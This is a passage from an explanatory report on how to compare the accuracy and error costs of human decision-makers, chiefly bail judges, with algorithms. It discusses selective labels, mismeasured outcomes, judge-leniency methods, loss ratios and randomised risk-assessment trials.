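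The gain appeared in a partly simulated version of the data. A model trained only on observed outcomes performed badly on cases that workers had dismissed, and the added judgments corrected this. But the researchers built the simulation so that workers were always right to dismiss a report. The simulation therefore shows that the method works if experts are correct when they agree, but it doesn't test whether they are.

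Experts may also agree because they share a mistake or a prejudice. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, accept that observed data alone cannot rule this out. Usually only one expert sees each case, so they check whether the model's prediction of a decision depends on the past decisions of many experts or of only a few. If it depends on many, they infer that the experts would agree.

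This may be a sensible way to use experts' knowledge when training a tool. It is much less useful for measuring an accuracy gap, because it counts the experts as correct wherever they agree. If every judge needlessly detained the same type of defendant, the method would count none of those detentions as errors.

Asking experts directly has a similar weakness. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients whose treatment prevented anyone from observing their neurological recovery. It scores models in the usual way where the outcome is certain and relies on experts' guesses elsewhere. These guesses may be the best evidence available, but a study that used them to compare doctors with a model would judge the doctors by other doctors' opinions.

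### Outcomes that are recorded wrongly

So far this report has treated recorded outcomes as correct but incomplete. They may also differ from the outcomes that matter. Courts want to prevent crime, for example, but their data show arrests. If judges released every defendant, there would be no selective labels, but arrests would still be an imperfect measure of crime.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 released defendants, and 200 in each commit a new crime. Police patrol the first neighbourhood more heavily and catch 60% of offenders there, but only 30% in the second, so 120 people are rearrested in the first and 60 in the second. An algorithm that predicts arrest will assign defendants a risk of 12% in the first neighbourhood and 6% in the second, although 20% of each group reoffends. These predictions would appear perfectly calibrated in a validation study that used arrests as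 the outcome.

Such errors also distort the count of false positives. *Estimating a Logistic Discrimination Functions*, a statistics paper on data where one group contains hidden members of the other, gives the example of burglary. Many burglaries never lead to a conviction, so when researchers compare convicted burglars with everyone else, the second group includes some burglars. If an algorithm flags one of them, the researchers will count a correct prediction as a false positive. Missed court dates are less prone to this problem because the court records who failed to appear.

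In the child welfare example, removal from home is a poor measure of danger because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues note, a child may be at risk in a family that needs help but not separation. A model that predicts removal would rank such a case low, and a call worker's decision to order a visit would look like a false positive. They also describe a health care algorithm that used patients' costs to estimate their need for care. Black patients in the United States often have lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm could give priority to healthier white patients.

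More data of the same kind will not reveal these errors. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Researchers can sometimes compare the label with another measure of the same thing, such as a different health outcome, or have specialists re-examine some of the records. Otherwise they may need a dedicated experiment.

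Worst-case bounds do not cover this problem, because they are calculated as if every recorded outcome were correct. In the swap, the range from 200 fewer cases to 300 more applies to misconduct as the court records it. If the court records misconduct as arrests, the number of crimes committed by the 500 newly detained defendants may differ from 200, and the range for crimes could lie partly outside the range for arrests.

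## Comparing lenient and strict judges with an algorithm

Judges in the same courthouse often release quite different shares of defendants, and in many courts the judge who hears a case depends on who is working that day. Over time, a lenient judge and a strict judge see similar groups of people. Suppose each hears 1,000 cases, and the lenient judge releases 900 defendants while the strict judge releases 800. At least 100 of the lenient judge's 900 are people whom the strict judge would have detained. Nobody knows what the strict judge's detainees would have done if released, but researchers can see how similar people behaved after the lenient judge released them.

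### Contraction

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this fact to build a method called contraction. It shrinks the lenient judge's group of released defendants until it is as small as the strict judge's, using the algorithm to choose whom to remove. With the two judges above, it works as follows:

1. Start with the lenient judge's 900 released defendants, of whom 135 missed a court date.
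2. Rank the 900 by the algorithm's predicted risk.
3. Remove the riskiest 100, as if the court had detained them. If 45 of them missed court, 800 released defendants and 90 missed court dates remain.
4. Compare this with the strict judge, who also released 800 of 1,000. If 108 of those 800 missed court, the algorithm does better by 18 missed court dates, with the same number of people in jail.

Every outcome in this calculation is on record, because the algorithm only detains people whom the lenient judge released.

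If 27 of the 50 people the algorithm ranks as riskiest in the same records missed court, detaining only those 50 would cut missed court dates from 135 to 108. The algorithm would then match the strict judge with half as many extra detentions. Detaining 100 of the 900 at random would prevent about 15 missed court dates and leave 120. The strict judge in this example is therefore better than chance at picking out riskier people, but worse than the algorithm.

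Contraction fails if the judges' caseloads differ. If the lenient judge works weekday mornings and mostly sees shoplifters, while the strict judge works weekend nights, the 90 and the 108 come from different kinds of people. Nobody knows what the lenient judge's 100 detainees would have done if released, so the method also cannot test a release rate above 90%, or an algorithm that would free some of those 100 and detain others instead. The result therefore applies to a combined system in which the lenient judge makes the first 100 detentions and the algorithm makes the next 100.

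The estimate is also noisy if the most lenient judge heard few cases. Differences in leniency provide no information about defendants whom every judge detains. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried to cover this group by using agreement among experts.

The lenient judge may also be unusually good at spotting risks that the records do not show. Her count of 135 missed court dates would then be low partly because of her skill, and the comparison would wrongly count that skill as the algorithm's.

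### Strict and lenient judges in New York

The New York bail study from the start of this report used the same idea on a much larger scale. In the working-paper version, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) analysed 758,027 defendants who were arrested between November 2008 and November 2013 and received a release decision from a judge. They set aside 203,338 cases for a final check and used the rest to train and test an algorithm that predicts risk from age, current charge and criminal record. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

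In the New York data, the outcome labelled "crime" in the paper is failure to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. The paper's headline reductions in crime are therefore reductions in missed court dates.

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. These recorded outcomes show that judges released many people who were predictably risky, but not whether the judges misjudged the risk or set a high threshold for detention.

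Comparing strict and lenient judges helps to separate these explanations. If strict judges ranked defendants as the algorithm does but had a lower threshold for detention, the additional defendants they detain would be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges release. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who worked in the same courthouse on the same day of the week in the same month. Within these groups, defendants' recorded characteristics appeared unrelated to the judge's leniency. They sorted the judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the other four released between 6.6 and 22.3 percentage points fewer.

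The second most lenient fifth of judges could have drawn all of their extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third came from that group. The table compares the judges' results with those of detaining the riskiest defendants first.

| Compared with the most lenient fifth | Second most lenient fifth | Average of the four stricter fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share of defendants whom the judges jailed | 6.6 points | 13.0 points |
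| Fall in missed court dates | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| Fall if they had jailed the same number, riskiest first | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| Extra jailing needed for the judges' own result, riskiest first | 2.8 points | 6.3 points |

On average, the stricter judges jailed about twice as many extra people as they needed to. These figures come from contraction and use no imputed outcomes. They are the study's best evidence that judges rank defendants badly, rather than just disagreeing about how many to detain.

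### The simulated re-ranking

Contraction can only add detentions, so it cannot be used to estimate how many people a court could safely release. To estimate this, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a full re-ranking, in which the algorithm orders all defendants by risk and releases the safest ones up to a chosen release rate. The algorithm releases some people whom judges detained, so the researchers imputed their outcomes.

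Missed court dates fell by 24.7% when the release rate was held constant. Alternatively, when the number of missed court dates was held constant, the share of defendants in jail fell from 26.4% to 15.4%, or about 42% fewer people. For every 10,000 defendants, that means about 280 fewer missed court dates or 1,100 fewer people in jail, but not both.

The researchers tested how much the results depend on imputing what detained people would have done if released. In the most pessimistic version, they assumed that everyone whom the most lenient fifth of judges would have detained would have missed court if released. The algorithm still kept 58.3% of its reduction in missed court dates and 44.2% of its reduction in jailing, leaving reductions of about 14% and 19%. Most of the reduction in missed court dates remains because it comes from detaining high-risk people whom judges released, and their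 outcomes are known. The reduction in jailing depends more on how detained people would have behaved.

This version is less pessimistic than the worst-case bounds in the previous section, which allow for the possibility that every detained person is dangerous. It uses the lenient judges' records to limit how many could be dangerous, so it relies on the same assumptions about caseloads and judges' skill as contraction does.

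Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the simulation on 151,461 felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large urban counties, this time counting both missed court dates and new arrests as misconduct. The algorithm reduced misconduct by 18.8% at the same release rate, or jailing by 24.5% at the same rate of misconduct. These figures rest entirely on imputation, because the national data do not identify the judges and so nobody can check the results by comparing lenient judges with strict ones.

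The researchers caution that their re-ranking figures are "not meant to suggest a policy in which algorithms actually make these decisions". They expect courts to use such tools as advice, which judges might not follow. The simulation assumes that judges always comply, and they say only a pilot could show the actual effect.

Even a randomised trial, such as the Wisconsin and Utah trials in the next section, may not show how an algorithm would perform on its own. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* explains that if no court in the trial lets the algorithm decide alone, the data give only bounds on its performance. So neither the 24.7% nor the 42% measures the effect of repealing a human-authority mandate.

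New York's judges already had a six-item checklist that produced a release recommendation. The study therefore compares the algorithm with judges who had some statistical help, although they seem to have given it only modest weight.

### When judges override a recommendation

When a mandate leaves the final decision to a judge, the judge often still receives an algorithm's recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied such a system in a large mid-Atlantic city, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw each defendant's risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. In this study, misconduct means a missed court date or a new arrest.

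A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people, or because she thinks a defendant's risk score is wrong. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared the misconduct rate among defendants each judge released with the rate that would have resulted if the algorithm had released the same share. For a judge who releases 85% of defendants, the algorithm would release the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

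Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group by extrapolating across judges. Suppose that for judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants, 12% of those released commit misconduct, and for judges who release 90%, 13% do. A straight line through those points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%. Since a judge who releases everyone does no selecting, 14% is the estimate for the whole group. Angelova and colleagues repeated this for a range of risk-score cutoffs to get an algorithmic benchmark for every judge's release rate.

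Angelova and colleagues found that overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points at the judges' existing release rates, or about 15% of the average misconduct rate. They estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Those two percentages also appear in the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. The other figures come from the 2023 working paper.

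The 90% estimate has a standard error of 6.1 points, so the data are consistent with anything from about 78% to all of the judges doing worse than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify reliably which ones beat it. But some of the variation between judges is real. Among 54 judges with enough cases, those predicted from the first half of their cases to be one point worse than the algorithm were about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

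The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for defendants with similar records, so they seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the other judges reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. Angelova and colleagues call their evidence on the reasons for these differences suggestive, and a sample of 62 judges can hardly support a stronger claim.

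### Extrapolating beyond the most lenient judge

The straight line is the weakest part of this method. In the example, it implies that 23% of the defendants detained by judges who release 90% would have committed misconduct. But those judges may all detain the same people because they are especially likely to commit misconduct. If the true figure for these detained defendants is 60%, the rate for the whole group is 17.7% instead of 14%, and the benchmark makes the algorithm look better than it is.

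Angelova and colleagues tested this by extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and using worst-case bounds for everyone beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The bound is this high because at the lower cutoffs there is usually at least one judge who releases everyone. Without the comparison across judges, the worst-case bounds on the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm would be 0% and 98%.

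Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, but this claim depends heavily on a single extrapolation. Random release would produce the misconduct rate of the whole population, which they estimate at 14.7%. The rate among the people the judges actually released was 15.9%, so the judges would have had a lower rate if they had released everyone.

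With 83% of defendants released, both figures can be right only if about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, which would make them much safer than the defendants the judges released. This is possible, but one would expect the detained group to be riskier, because the judges detained 46% of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining and only 12% of the others. The 14.7% has a standard error of one point, and an error that large would move the 9% by about six points. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points. The evidence that most judges do worse than the algorithm is considerably stronger than the evidence that most do worse than chance.

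### Differences in judges' skill

The results of both studies could be wrong if lenient judges are better or worse than strict ones at using information outside the records. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training an algorithm only on defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges. If those judges were unusually good at screening out dangerous people, their released defendants would be safer than their records suggest, and the algorithm would predict too little misconduct among people whom other judges released. Its predictions were about right for defendants released by each of the four stricter groups of judges. The researchers also compared times when the same judge released more or fewer people, and found no difference in missed court dates among released defendants with the same predicted risk.

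These checks support the judge comparisons more than the re-ranking, because they only compare released defendants with each other. The most lenient fifth of judges still detained 17.1% of the people they saw, and checks of this kind cannot show how those people would have behaved if released.

Kleinberg and colleagues also tested whether judges' unrecorded information improved their decisions. They trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the records, without any data on who missed court. They then started with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges and detained those whom the model predicted judges were most likely to jail. When they raised the jailing rate by 6.6 percentage points, to match the second most lenient fifth, missed court dates fell by 13.4%, compared with 9.9% under the judges' own decisions. So whatever made judges depart from their usual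 practice seems, on average, to have made their decisions worse.

That average may obscure cases in which the unrecorded information was vital, such as the out-of-county charges behind some of the unusual rulings in Harris County. The average is also consistent with the mid-Atlantic results, where a minority of judges appeared to use such information well. Kleinberg and colleagues reported that the algorithm beat each of New York's 25 busiest judges, but their comparison uses imputed outcomes, which would not reflect a judge's skill in using unrecorded information.

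Angelova and colleagues allow for differences in skill more directly. Many studies that use judges' leniency assume that a strict judge detains everyone a lenient judge would detain, plus some others. In bail decisions, this effectively means that all judges are equally good at predicting misconduct. That assumption fails in the mid-Atlantic data, where judges with similar release rates had quite different misconduct rates. Their extrapolation requires only a reliable estimate of the average relationship between release and misconduct across judges.

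That could still fail if the more lenient judges were also more skilled. Misconduct would then rise too slowly with the release rate, the line would end too low, and the algorithm would look too good. Angelova and colleagues report that the better judges are spread evenly across release rates, but they identify those judges by comparing them with the extrapolated benchmark, so this is not an independent check. The risk is smallest at the lower cutoffs, where some judges release everyone and skill at choosing has no effect.

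### What else judges may care about

Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because the law gives judges a narrow task, which reduces the risk of omitted payoffs. They argue that the same method would be misleading for sentencing, where judges also consider factors such as deterrence and remorse.

At the judges' release rate, the algorithm that predicts missed court dates also reduced new arrests by 11.1% and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. An algorithm trained to predict arrests for those three crimes reduced them by 57.3%, from 1.4% of defendants to 0.6%, and still produced fewer missed court dates than the judges. Judges were therefore not accepting more missed court dates in exchange for less violence. Like the rest of the re-ranking, these figures use imputed outcomes.

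Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of the people judges jailed and 90.1% of those the algorithm jailed. When the researchers required the algorithm to jail no more people from each group than the judges did, it kept almost all of its advantage. The results also changed little when they held the algorithm to the judges' release rate in each three-month period, in case full jails had forced judges to release people.

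Judges may put more weight on serious crimes, so Angelova and colleagues gave each type of misconduct a social cost, using the lowest available estimate. They assigned zero cost to releases without misconduct. On this measure, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same as before. The share also stayed similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new violent arrests. So the result does not depend on treating a missed court date and an assault as equally bad.

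Weighting by social cost cannot account for judges' goals other than preventing misconduct. Neither the New York data nor this test measures how detention affects a defendant's job or family. Kleinberg and colleagues used a 1981 Philadelphia experiment to look for indirect evidence of how well judges balance all their goals. The experiment gave eight of 16 judges bail guidelines based on statistical predictions, and those judges' decisions matched the guidelines more often than the other judges' decisions did. Kleinberg and colleagues infer that the judges had not already been balancing their goals well, since judges who were doing so would have had no reason to change.

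Another explanation is that a recommendation can change what a judge risks by making a decision. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, and the results are consistent with the recommendations making leniency less risky for the judge, who might, for example, expect less blame for releasing someone if the official advice supported it. The Philadelphia judges may have changed their decisions for the same reason, without having misjudged anyone's risk.

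Angelova and colleagues found similar results within groups of defendants defined by race, age, education and severity of charge, so favouring one of these groups is less likely to explain the judges' errors. They also note that the law in their city forbids judges to consider anything except the risk of misconduct. This is a good reason to call departures from the risk ranking legal mistakes, but it does not make them welfare losses.

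Suppose a judge releases a single parent with a 25% risk of misconduct and detains a man without dependants whose risk is 20%. Both studies would count this as a bad ranking. Compared with the algorithm's choice to release the man instead, it adds an expected $1,000 in misconduct costs at the earlier illustrative price of $20,000 per case. But if jail would harm the parent and her children by over $1,000 more than it would harm the man, the judge's choice does less harm overall at the same release rate, despite the higher expected misconduct.

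## Deciding what each kind of error costs

Comparing the harm done by judges and algorithms requires deciding how bad jail is relative to a missed court date or a new arrest. The loss ratio, *r*, is the cost of one false positive (a needless detention) divided by the cost of one false negative (a case of misconduct). At the earlier illustrative costs of $10,000 and $20,000, *r* is 0.5. The ratio is enough to rank two decision-makers, because doubling both costs doubles each decision-maker's total and leaves the ranking unchanged. Dollar amounts are needed only to calculate how much better one of them is.

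### The threshold that a ratio implies

A loss ratio also implies a threshold for acting. Take a case with a risk *p* of the bad outcome, and count the cost of a false negative as 1. Leaving the case alone has an expected cost of *p*. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *r*, because it is a mistake only if the bad outcome would not have happened. Acting is therefore cheaper when

*p* > (1 − *p*) × *r*, or equivalently *p* > *r* / (1 + *r*)

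| Loss ratio | How the two errors compare | Act when the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One miss is as bad as 100 false alarms | 1% |
| 0.1 | One miss is as bad as 10 false alarms | 9% |
| 0.5 | One miss is as bad as 2 false alarms | 33% |
| 1 | The two are equally bad | 50% |
| 2 | One false alarm is as bad as 2 misses | 67% |
| 10 | One false alarm is as bad as 10 misses | 91% |

The rule also works backwards, so anyone who uses a threshold has implicitly chosen a ratio. The recommended thresholds for tamoxifen, 1.66% to 3%, imply that a missed case of breast cancer is between 32 and 59 times as bad as a needless prescription.

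This derivation assumes correct decisions do no harm, but a woman whose biopsy finds cancer still goes through a biopsy. *Decision curve analysis revisited* accounts for this by starting from the profit of treating someone who has the disease and the loss from treating someone who doesn't. The threshold is then the loss divided by the sum of the two, which is the same rule with *r* equal to loss divided by profit. On this reading, a false negative counts only for the harm that acting would have prevented. If treatment would have helped a patient only a little, missing her disease was a small error, even if she became very ill.

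In the invented screening programme from earlier, the algorithm found 35 more cancers than the readers and made 993 more false recalls. It is better only if 35 is greater than 993 × *r*, so *r* must be below 35/993, or about 0.035. The matching risk threshold is 35/1,028, or 3.4%, because the algorithm recalls 1,028 more people than the readers do and finds 35 more cancers. A programme that would willingly recall a group of people with a 3.4% risk of cancer should prefer the algorithm.

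The break-even ratio is one divided by the number of extra false recalls per extra cancer found, so it rises and falls with the base rate. The readers scored higher on accuracy because accuracy implies a ratio of one, which is above break-even. The algorithm scored higher on balanced accuracy, which in this population implies a ratio of 700/99,300. That ratio is below break-even and treats a missed cancer as about 142 times as bad as a false recall.

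### Net benefit and decision curves

Researchers who don't know the right ratio can report results for many. The usual method in medicine is decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, according to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. It calculates a net benefit at each risk threshold:

Net benefit = (sensitivity × base rate) − ((1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × *r*)

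The first term is the share of people whose disease the test finds. The second is the share it falsely flags, converted into the same unit by the loss ratio. The table gives the results for the screening example, multiplied by 100,000 so that the unit is one cancer found.

| Risk threshold | Loss ratio | Readers | Algorithm | Recall everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.005 | 510 | 540 | 201 |
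| 1% | 0.010 | 495 | 520 | −303 |
| 3.4% | 0.035 | 420 | 420 | −2,800 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 368 | 351 | −4,526 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 194 | 119 | −10,333 |

At a threshold of 5%, the readers do as much good as a test that found 368 cancers and made no false recalls. Recalling nobody always has a net benefit of zero. The algorithm's net benefit is negative at thresholds above about 12%, and the readers' is negative above 15%. A programme with a threshold above 15% should therefore use neither.

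A decision curve plots these figures against the threshold and is most useful when other measures conflict. *Decision curve analysis* gives the example of two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had a higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't tell from those two facts which model to use, but net benefit combines ranking and calibration in a single comparison.

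The table keeps the algorithm at one operating point, whereas in a normal decision curve the analyst uses the model's predicted risk to reclassify every patient at each threshold. A study can't do this for human readers, because its data contain only the decisions they actually made. If it lets the algorithm adapt to every ratio but holds the readers' decisions fixed, it favours the algorithm at ratios far from the one the readers had in mind. Readers who learned that missed cancers were twice as bad as they had thought would presumably recall more people.

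Someone still has to decide which thresholds are reasonable. *Decision curve analysis revisited* calls the ratio behind them "typically subjective" and says it varies between clinicians and between patients. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage*, for example, reports net benefit at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, because these are above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8–3.5% but below the point where doing nothing would be unreasonable. Only the second reason concerns the costs of the errors. If the response to a high score is just to watch the patient more closely, it might be worthwhile at a risk of 2%, which is within the usual bleeding rate.

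### Where a ratio can come from

One way to choose a ratio is to price the consequences of each error in money. This makes very different harms comparable and is the only approach that leads directly to a total cost. Angelova and colleagues priced only misconduct, giving each type a social cost. They could leave out the price of detention because they compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate. Deciding whether a court should detain fewer people requires both prices. The main danger is that an analyst prices only the harms that are easy to price and counts the rest as zero, which overstates the relative cost of whichever error has better data.

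Researchers can also ask people what they would accept, such as how many false recalls they would tolerate to find one more cancer. In the screening example, the algorithm would be better if they answered 50, a ratio of 0.02, and the readers would be better if they answered 20, a ratio of 0.05. Such answers can include fear and inconvenience, which have no market price, but they depend on who answers and how well they understand a biopsy or a week in jail. Patients face both kinds of error, so they can weigh one against the other. In bail, needless detention harms the defendant and a new crime harms someone else, so a survey of likely victims could give a very different ratio from a survey of defendants.

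The law is a third source, with more authority than a survey or an economist's estimate but much less precision. Taken literally, William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a ratio of 10 and a threshold of 91%. But the maxim concerns convictions, and bail laws are less explicit. New York's law told judges to consider only the risk of missing court. That establishes which outcome counts, but not how many needless detentions are worth one missed court date. Federal law requires clear and convincing evidence before a judge detains someone as dangerous. This suggests that lawmakers took needless detention seriously, but the standard applies to the evidence for the judge's finding and doesn't translate into a percentage on a risk scale.

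### Inferring the ratio from past decisions

The fourth source is what decision-makers already do. If a judge detains everyone whose risk is above 25% and releases everyone else, she behaves as if *r* were one third. *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (2021) uses this logic. It assumes that judges use cash bail to prevent missed court dates, and that they rationally minimise the combined cost of imposing bail and missed court dates. If some judges use bail as punishment, a possibility the paper disregards, their punitiveness will show up in the model as a strong aversion to missed court dates.

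Inferred ratios are also awkward for measuring the welfare lost through human decisions, because using them means assuming that the judges' priorities are right. The method could show that a judge applies her priorities inconsistently, but not that those priorities are wrong.

A judge's priorities are hard to recover from her decisions, which reflect both what she wants and what she believes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that judges may react to irrelevant signals from briefs, lawyers and defendants, as well as to real information about risk. An analyst who assumes the judge's beliefs are accurate will mistake her reactions to irrelevant signals for preferences. Fitting a model to her decisions doesn't remove the ambiguity. Manchanda and colleagues point out that many equally accurate models of the same decisions can rely on completely different variables, so a good model that gives weight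 to a defendant's age doesn't prove that the judge does. They also found that the Harris County magistrates had distinct ways of deciding, so there may be no single ratio of error costs to infer for judges as a group.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, developed a way to separate decision-makers' preferences from their skill, and applied it to radiologists who diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. They criticise the standard approach for attributing all differences between decision-makers to preferences. Their method requires patients to be assigned to radiologists almost at random, so that each radiologist sees about the same share of people with pneumonia.

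Imagine two radiologists who each read 1,000 X-rays, of which 50 show pneumonia:

| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed | 70 | 100 |
| Cases missed | 10 | 15 |
| Cases found | 40 | 35 |
| False alarms | 30 | 65 |

Researchers can observe the first two rows, because missed patients tend to come back. They don't know that there are 50 cases, but as long as both radiologists have the same number, they can work out that B finds five fewer and raises 35 more false alarms. B must be less skilled than A, because a radiologist with A's skill who worried more about missing pneumonia would miss fewer cases than A. Someone who looked only at the number of diagnoses might overlook this and conclude that B worries more.

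Once the researchers have estimated a radiologist's skill, and therefore the ROC curve available to that person, they can infer from the chosen point on the curve how the radiologist weighs missed cases against false alarms. If the radiologist could diagnose pneumonia in ten more patients, one of whom has it, and declines to, then the radiologist treats a missed case as no worse than nine false alarms. The data alone only narrow down skill and preferences, and separating the two precisely requires assumptions about the shape of the curves.

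Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more of it, a pattern that differences in preferences alone cannot produce. Skill can also affect how often someone should act. If missing pneumonia is much worse than a false alarm, a radiologist who often can't tell the two apart should diagnose pneumonia more often than a colleague who can. This is a reason to distrust any loss ratio inferred only from how often people act.

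Ashesh Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) tests whether any ratio could justify a judge's decisions, rather than estimating her ratio. The researcher first decides which characteristics may legitimately affect the judge's preferences, such as the charge, and which may matter only because they help predict misconduct, such as age. A judge with accurate beliefs should then apply one threshold to all defendants facing the same charge.

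For example, suppose 40% of the young defendants she released on a certain charge committed misconduct, and records from more lenient judges show that at most 30% of the older defendants she detained on that charge would have done so. Her threshold must be at least 40%, because the people she released should on average be below it, but no more than 30%, because the people she detained should be above it. No threshold satisfies both conditions, so no loss ratio can explain her decisions. Her predictions must be wrong, even if she knew things about individual defendants that the records leave out.

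Rambachan applied the test to New York judges, and some failed it. A failure is stronger evidence of error than a gap at an assumed ratio, because it holds at every ratio. But the result still depends on which characteristics may affect preferences. A judge who deliberately gives young people a second chance would fail the test without mispredicting anything.

### Omitted payoffs

The wish to give young people a second chance is an omitted payoff, something the decision-maker rightly cares about that the algorithm's target leaves out. In the threshold rule, an omitted payoff makes *r* differ from person to person. For the single parent in the earlier example, *r* might be 0.5, so a judge should detain her only if her risk is above 33%. For the man without dependants, it might be 0.2, which gives a threshold of 17%. A judge who releases her at a risk of 25% and detains him at 20% is therefore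 following the rule. Ranking defendants by risk alone amounts to assuming that *r* is the same for everyone.

An omitted payoff that is the same for every defendant does not change the order in which a court should detain them. If detention is worse for all defendants than an analyst thought, the court should detain fewer people, but it should still start with the riskiest. Only payoffs that vary between defendants can justify releasing a riskier person instead of a safer one, and they have to outweigh the added misconduct, as with the single parent. Researchers can therefore calculate how large an omitted payoff would have to be to cancel an accuracy gap, much as they use sensitivity analysis to calculate how much unrecorded information would have to matter.

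The word "rightly" matters in the definition because a judge who gave less weight to the harm of jailing Black defendants would also have a ratio that varied from person to person, and her decisions might pass a test of consistency. But that preference should not lower the estimated cost of her errors. Which payoffs count is a moral and legal question to settle before calculating costs.

### The Wisconsin trial

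Most of the bail studies so far compared judges and algorithms using existing records. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and reported the loss ratios that would favour each decision-maker. At a defendant's first hearing, the judge chooses between cash bail and release on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score the risk of missing court, of new criminal activity and of new violent crime. Each jurisdiction sets a fixed formula that turns the scores into a recommendation.

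The study covered 1,891 first arrests, and whether the judge saw the PSA in each case was decided at random. A false positive here means cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested for a new crime after release on a signature bond. This isn't the same as needless detention, because some defendants pay their bail, and some with signature bonds stay in jail for other reasons.

Random assignment solves part of the selective labels problem. Cases decided with the score and cases decided without it should contain the same share of defendants who would stay out of trouble if released. If judges who saw the score released 20 more of these defendants per 1,000 cases than judges who didn't, they must also have imposed needless bail on 20 fewer. Researchers can count these releases, so they can calculate the difference in false positives without knowing the number in either group.

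When judges hadn't seen the recommendation, their decisions differed from it in slightly over 30% of cases. They agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often when they had seen it, but seeing it made no statistically significant difference to their overall error rate or to the rate of either kind of error.

No court in the trial used the score alone to make decisions, so the researchers could calculate only worst-case bounds on the difference between score and judge. These bounds are fairly narrow where the two usually agree. They were enough to show that relying on the score alone would lead to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions. The difference in false negatives was generally not statistically significant.

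The researchers then tested every loss ratio from 0.01 to 100. At ratios of 1.78 and above, the judge did clearly better than the score alone. Below 1.78, neither was clearly better. The comparison was inconclusive among white defendants and among women.

These results are less favourable to judges than they may sound. A ratio of 1.78 means that needless cash bail is nearly twice as bad as a new crime, and it implies a threshold of 64%. Only about a quarter of the defendants in the data were arrested for a new crime, so a court that applied this ratio would require cash bail from very few people. At such ratios, whoever imposes less cash bail tends to do better, and the judge was more lenient than the score. Many people would put the ratio below one, where the trial doesn't settle which of the two does better. On the other hand, the data don't show that a harsh score would do well even when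 *r* is very small, although it should at least miss fewer future crimes.

The trial also provides little evidence about better algorithms. The PSA is a simple checklist, unlike the model Kleinberg and colleagues trained on hundreds of thousands of cases, and its recommendation depends on the threshold the county chose. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, on the same inputs, and it too recommended needless bail more often than the judge imposed it. The only cases they found where a judge should follow the PSA had fairly high scores and a warning of violence, and following it in those cases improved the worst-case difference in error rates by just 0.004.

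The data are interim and cover around 40% of the trial's cases. The researchers present the results as an illustration of their method rather than as the trial's final findings.

### Costs that depend on what would have happened otherwise

The Wisconsin analysis classifies defendants by what they would do if released. It ignores what they would do if the judge imposed bail. In the earlier *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), researchers had already tried to take both into account in the same trial, by estimating for how many defendants cash bail would be best at different costs of an unnecessarily harsh decision and of a bad outcome. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, develop the idea further using a trial of the PSA in four Utah counties. They distinguish four types of defendant:

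| Type | New arrest if released without bail? | New arrest under cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Likely to reoffend either way ("hopeless" in the paper) | Yes | Yes |

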